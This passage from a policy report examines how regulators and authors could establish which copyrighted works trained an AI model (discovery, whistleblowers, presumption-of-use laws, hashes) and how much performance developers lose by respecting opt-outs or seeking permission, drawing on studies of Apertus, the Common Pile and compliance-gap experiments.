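Discovery is also slow when the dispute is about the training data itself. In 2024 lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company had set up, before OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of the results. Courts usually keep such material confidential, so a regulator may learn nothing from it. European courts can order disclosure too, but normally only after the claimant has presented reasonable evidence, which is hard for an author to get without access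 to the dataset.

### Employees who report

An employee can reveal a dataset while the developer is still using it. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and EU whistleblower protection has covered such reports since August 2026.

Few insiders have spoken publicly about training data. The best-known is Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who helped gather web data and argued in October 2024 that the company's use of it broke copyright law. An employee may know only part of a dataset, or be mistaken about a licence that another department negotiated. A regulator would have to check an employee's report against company records, which the AI Office can demand. But a report that names a dataset makes it much easier for the regulator to ask a precise question.

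### Presuming that the work was used

Legislators could also spare authors from having to prove that a developer used their work. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes that the developer did unless the developer proves otherwise.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, asks the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that copyrighted works were used to train any generative model on the EU market whose provider has not fully met the transparency duties the Parliament wants. A provider that lost in court would also pay the copyright owner's reasonable legal costs. Members adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026), but it does not bind the Commission.

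Those duties would include an itemised list of every protected work used in training. Since copyright covers nearly everything people write, a list for 10 trillion tokens could run to billions of entries. Few providers would manage to compile one, so the presumption might apply to almost all of them.

The European Commission did not mention the presumption in its reply. It described the existing training-data summary and promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders get information, and to look into ways of strengthening their position in enforcement. The reply does not rule out a presumption in a later copyright reform, but it does not commit the Commission to one.

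France has come closer to passing one. A bill by the senator Laure Darcos would apply in civil cases once some clue from a model's development, deployment or output makes it plausible that the work was used (Le Fil IA, *IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). The developer need not have failed a transparency duty, and a paragraph recited by the model might be enough. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time for it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). A committee approved a compromise on 18 November, but the next day amendments from the far-right National Rally were slowing the bill again, after similar efforts by President Macron's party (Burnod, *PPL Darcos*, 2026).

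Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill and would prefer a tax. Industry groups warn that some models could leave France, but Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they have named none. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, argues that developers would face the impossible task of proving a negative and that lawsuits would multiply.

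A developer that has kept its training data can search it for a given work, so the objection about proving a negative is too strong in that case. Before inserting their documents, Banaei's team searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's released training data for passages of 40 or more matching words. A frontier developer could do the same for a novel. It would be harder to convince a court that the dataset it searched was complete, but a hash deposited before training would help. A presumption would give developers a reason to keep such evidence, because those without records would lose.

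Proof that a developer had trained on a work would not make the use unlawful. In the EU, the developer could admit the use and still rely on the exception for text and data mining if the owner had not opted out.

### During a run or afterwards

| Route | What it requires | When a regulator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and a close reference model | During the run only with the developer's checkpoints |
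| Extraction | Permission to prompt the model | Usually after release |
| Canaries | Strings planted before collection, and token probabilities | During the run only with the developer's checkpoints |
| Proof of training data | A commitment before training, then checkpoints | During the run |
| Discovery | A lawsuit | Usually years later |
| Whistleblowers | An informed employee | At any time |
| Presumption of use | A new law and a lawsuit | Afterwards |

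At present, only whistleblowers are likely to give a regulator evidence about a training run in progress. More evidence is technically possible, but no law requires a developer to deposit a hash or share checkpoints. The AI Office's power to demand documents may not cover a model still in training.

Requiring a hash of the training data at the start of each large run would place little burden on developers and reveal no trade secrets. It would also give the regulator dated notice of the run, which no data rule now provides. To stop a run based on that notice, the regulator would need a separate power to inspect the dataset and act on what it found. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to deposit further hashes as the run produced new data, and a verifier would need to trust the software that recorded them.

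## How much would a frontier developer lose if it had to ask?

Consent gives a regulator leverage over a training run only if losing the data would hurt the developer. In the best experiment so far, leaving out every website that had opted out made almost no difference to a small model's general knowledge and lowered its score in medicine by about two points. Having to ask for everything would reduce performance more, because authors have openly licensed only a small part of the web. Nobody has published a measurement of that loss in a model close to the frontier, and a frontier developer has other data it can use without any author's permission.

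### The compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, define the "data compliance gap" as the difference in performance between two otherwise identical models, one of which was trained only on data that respects opt-outs. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and removed every page whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl made its copy. The filter cut 8% of the tokens, and the sites that lost the most pages were mainly news, technology and health sites.

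The team then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Averaged over ten standard tests, the unrestricted model scored 42.5% and the compliant one 42.8%. The compliant model's lead came from one erratic test of what pronouns refer to. On the other nine, the unrestricted model was ahead by 0.3 points. The researchers next removed 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out, and the average was 42.6%.

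Republished articles probably explain much of this. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. Filtering reduced this share to 0.267%, so about three quarters of the matches remained, many of them in copies on other sites.

Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant data and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. In one version, they put back medical sites that had opted out. The score on questions drawn from biomedical papers rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a test of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Putting back news sites, or maths and science sites, made no consistent difference.

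A frontier developer could lose more than this. Both small models drew their 100 billion tokens from a much larger supply, so the filter changed the mixture without making text scarce. A run of more than 10 trillion tokens also depends on the quantity of text available. Larger models also absorb more from individual articles. On a quiz that Fan's team wrote from New York Times stories, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 24.4% with half a billion parameters and 36.4% with 7 billion, which suggests that removing the articles would hurt a large model more. The researchers leave open whether the gap grows with scale.

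### Models built on permission

The compliance gap measures what a developer loses by respecting refusals, which is different from what it would lose by asking first. The Swiss project Apertus, which trains open models on data that respects opt-outs, faced both kinds of filtering question when it added images. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that excluding sites known to refuse AI crawlers removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with pictures. Keeping only sites that appeared in an existing database of robots.txt files would have discarded about 96%. The second rule is still not an opt-in, because nobody had asked those sites for permission, but it shows how much the loss depends on how a developer treats sites whose preferences it doesn't know.

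The Common Pile comes much closer to an opt-in. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and software. They searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a licence on a web page often covers only one picture. They also left out text written by language models, since it is unsettled whether anyone can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

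The team trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and amount of training, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on science, general knowledge and code, but badly on everyday common sense, such as choosing the likely next step in a described scene. The Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

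However, Comma's rivals were models from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. The Common Pile is too small for a training run of that length. The 2-trillion-token version of Comma already repeated some sources 16 times, and a 36-trillion-token run with the same mixture would repeat them almost 300 times.

Results for other permission-based datasets are similar. The French company Pleias trained two tiny models, of 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on its own open collection, and *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that they performed about as well as models trained on closed or unlicensed data. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared datasets by training matched models on each. Models trained on the English part of Common Corpus or on the Comma dataset did worse than those trained on any of the curated datasets of mixed or unspecified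 licence.

A third permissive collection, *MixtureVitae* (2025), came close to FineWeb-Edu on average, but almost entirely because of two tests where training on question-and-answer material helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. MixtureVitae was designed to include a large share of reasoning, maths and instruction data, some of it synthetic. This suggests that a developer with less text can recover some of the loss by choosing that text better.

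Apertus, developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is the largest model family that honours opt-outs retroactively and publishes its data. Version 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, enough for the top size band on the EU form. According to *Apertus* (2025), the opt-out filter removed more tokens from the English data than from the rest.

Apertus's developers say they used only permissively licensed sources. But Kandpal's team points out that the usual licence on web collections such as FineWeb covers the compilation, not the pages inside it. So most people whose writing is in Apertus's web text have consented only in the sense that they have not refused.

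Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. The scores below are percentages, and each model answered directly, without reasoning at length first. Google publishes Gemma's parameters but not its training data, while OLMo's developer publishes both.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Maths (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
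| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |

Guessing would score 25% on the science test, so Apertus has barely started on it. Gemma 4 has fewer than half of Apertus's 70 billion parameters and is not Google's strongest model, so the distance to the frontier is greater than the table shows. An engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy, which uses Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

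Opt-outs can explain only part of that gap. Apertus 1.5 kept the opt-out rules of version 1.0, yet the smaller model's programming score before post-training rose from 48.6% to 81.8% after the team raised maths and code from 15% to 41% of the text in the last main stage of pretraining. Money was also a constraint, and the team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on half the planned tokens to save resources for the next version. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the data, as a developer at AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Ibrahim. Nobody has trained an Apertus model with the excluded material put back, so the size of that share is unknown.

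### What a developer could use instead

The easiest substitute is the copy a developer already has. Unless a rule applies retroactively, as Apertus's voluntary rule does, a publisher that opts out today withholds only its future pages. How long old text stays useful depends on the subject. A 2019 explanation of photosynthesis is still good, but a 2019 guide to a software library may be useless. The economist Christian Peukert stresses this point in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), the European Parliament study that favoured a statutory licence, and cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. The supply of new human answers can therefore shrink even if nobody refuses consent.

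Developers can refresh their stockpile of data by buying licences. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, at $3,000 a book, gives another rough guide. At that rate, a million books would cost $3 billion, though the price reflected the piracy and an ordinary licence should cost less. A frontier developer could afford such sums for material it badly wanted, but it would have no reason to pay them for the whole web. Peukert expects developers to deal with a few large rightsholders to save on negotiation.

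Conversations with users cost less and are harder for a rival to copy. Unlike crawled pages, they show what people ask for and where the model fails them. Consent also applies to them, through a privacy setting, but the developer designs the setting and chooses its default. No frontier developer has published an estimate of how much its users' data adds to performance.

Synthetic data can greatly reduce how much human text a developer needs. Pleias reports in *SYNTH* that it trained two small reasoning models on fewer than 200 billion synthetic tokens, 10 to 50 times less data than models of similar or lower performance needed. But the model that writes the synthetic text must first be trained on human writing, so a developer that already has a strong model can manage with much less new human text than a newcomer.

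The fullest public evidence from 2026 on where gains come from is the record that Xu and colleagues kept of Apertus 1.5 as it went through post-training. They averaged its scores over 37 tests after each stage:

| Stage completed | What the stage trains on | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with checkable answers | 49.3 | 55.3 |
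| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 54.8 | 61.2 |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and software rewards the attempts that pass a check. This can require little training material. For a side experiment on maths, the team used 15,984 problems, and the model wrote all the practice text itself. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model reason before answering raised its MATH-500 score from 51.2% to 71.4%. In Fan's experiment, opt-outs changed the average score by 0.3 points. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but post-training clearly changed scores far more than the opt-out filter did, and hardly any of the post-training depended on a publisher's permission. Frontier developers do not publish a breakdown of this kind.

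Apertus also benefited from distillation, in which one model learns from the output of a stronger one. In one experiment, about a third of the post-training conversations contained reasoning written by a larger model. With reasoning switched on, this raised scores on maths tests by 7 to 18 points but lowered scores on following instructions by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning attempts fell into repetition and never finished. Alibaba's Qwen wrote the reasoning for some of the picture questions. Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, so although Apertus removed every opted-out website from its own pretraining data, it may have taken in some of the same material through Qwen.

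Leading American developers want a say over who trains on their models' output, roughly as authors want a say over who trains on their writing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now share information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. Distillation helps a company that is behind more than the company in front, which can learn only from its own models. But a leading developer can still use a large internal model to train the one it sells.

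### Where a refusal still hurts

Specialist text is hard to replace when a few publishers hold most of it and other sites seldom reprint it. This probably explains why medicine showed a gap and news did not.

Permitted data is richest in the sciences. The Common Pile draws on open-access medical papers, scientific preprints, patents and a great deal of software, and Comma was strongest in those subjects. A model trained only on permitted text would be better at chemistry than at football, while regulators worried about weapons or hacking would want the reverse.

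A developer that had to ask would lose more in smaller languages than in English. *The German Commons* (2025) assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1.5% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Danish and Slovak have far fewer speakers than German, so they probably have even less openly licensed text. An opt-in rule could therefore leave a European model worse at European languages, unless governments or publishers opened their archives.

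A stockpile of already collected data cannot supply current news, but a chatbot can fetch it when a user asks. A boycott by news publishers would therefore hurt the product but would not affect the training run.

Owners of music and pictures have a stronger position, at least against companies that generate songs or images. A summary of a song cannot teach a model how the song sounds, and Suno even bypassed YouTube's protection to copy recordings. Image generators can train on some openly licensed pictures, such as CommonCanvas, a set of about 70 million Creative Commons images that Kandpal and colleagues mention. Opt-outs work badly for pictures because some datasets keep only the address of the server that hosts each image, and Xu's team concluded that they could not apply website refusals to those datasets. Losing some pictures matters less for a general-purpose model that mainly has to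 understand them than for an image generator.

### Who pays for tighter rules

A new developer has no stockpile of data collected before the refusals, no users whose conversations it could train on and no budget for a hundred licences. Biga warns that the friction of consent rules could permanently lock some companies out. A safety regulator might not mind having fewer developers to supervise, but those that remained would be the richest, with the most lawyers, and the least burdened by the data rule.

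Strict rules also penalise developers that publish their data. Kandpal's team notes that legal complaints have forced the takedown of at least one open dataset, the Pile. Companies that keep their datasets secret don't face such takedowns. Regulators who want more visibility into training should worry about a system that makes publishing a dataset riskier than keeping it secret.

Researchers are in a similar position. The EU's research exception still applies when an owner opts out, but a server that blocks every bot will also block a linguist's bot, just as news sites already block the Internet Archive. Creative Commons wants a broader research exception that would let scientists share the datasets they mined, so that others could repeat their research. It also proposes a levy to support open information sources, without giving individual owners a right to payment.

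Developers could also move. Biga argues that companies can easily relocate data-intensive work, so Europe cannot ignore looser rules elsewhere. The AI Act's rules on training abroad are meant to remove the advantage of moving, but no court has tested them. Even a European company that stays can avoid pretraining by downloading and adapting a Chinese model such as Qwen, which leaves the question of consent to Alibaba. European regulators would then be supervising a company that knew very little about how its model was trained.

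### The economic case for permissive rules

Biga's Meta-funded paper for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, estimates the cost of requiring consent. In its central scenario, replacing the EU's opt-out with an opt-in would forfeit €942 billion of potential extra output by 2035. An exception with no opt-out would deliver €1.2 trillion in the same scenario, so the right to refuse costs €258 billion. Biga argues that an opt-in gives so many people a veto that nobody can use the data. Biga adds that European developers have already invested on the basis of the present law, and that changing it now would itself deter investment.

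Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026) give a lower estimate in *The TDM equation*, which Google and the trade association CCIA Europe commissioned. They put €600 billion a year at risk if the EU restricts commercial data mining. CCIA Europe (2026) has campaigned for the Commission to keep the data-mining exception, endorse robots.txt as the way to opt out and avoid mandatory licences. Bruegel, an economic think tank, wants the exception broadened and calls the AI Act's limits on reusing copyrighted content unwarranted and costly.

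These totals depend on how much one expects AI to raise productivity. The forecasts that Thelle and colleagues compare put its net contribution to annual productivity growth between 0.07% and 0.65%. Of their €600 billion, €175 billion is the cost of adopting AI a year later because companies are unsure of the law, not because data is missing. Biga's €942 billion exceeds the entire amount that Thelle's team thinks a restriction would endanger, although the two studies define their totals differently.

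Thelle and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which a model trained without data mining scored 0.25 for complex reasoning, compared with 0.51 for one trained with it. Fan's team found almost no loss, but under a much milder restriction that left their compliant model 92% of the tokens. The 50% fall is evidence against abolishing the exception, but weak evidence about the effect of the present opt-out. It also doesn't account for developers buying, generating or distilling some of what they had lost.

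Thelle and colleagues also cite Peukert's earlier finding that AI research, patents and start-ups have grown faster in countries with broad copyright exceptions. This is a correlation, and those countries may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies to begin with. Peukert nevertheless ranked the unpaid opt-out last in the study for the Parliament, and cited evidence that creators produce less once they learn that AI companies train on their work.

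Rightsholders can also use Peukert against Biga's argument about vetoes. After file-sharing wrecked the old music market, licensed services won back more listeners than lawsuits did. On YouTube, software recognises copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets the owner block it or earn money from it. By 2021, owners had chosen to earn money in more than 90% of hundreds of millions of claims. Millions of people can hold a veto without paralysing a market if software can ask them all at once. But Peukert does not support everything rightsholders want, because the study's goal is to keep new work coming and it finds no economic reason to pay for old work for its own sake.

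Rightsholders also respond to the industry's figures by arguing that if a model really loses half its reasoning ability without their work, the work must be worth a great deal, and developers can afford to pay for it. And if a model loses almost nothing when developers respect refusals, as Fan and colleagues found, then respecting them is not much of a burden.
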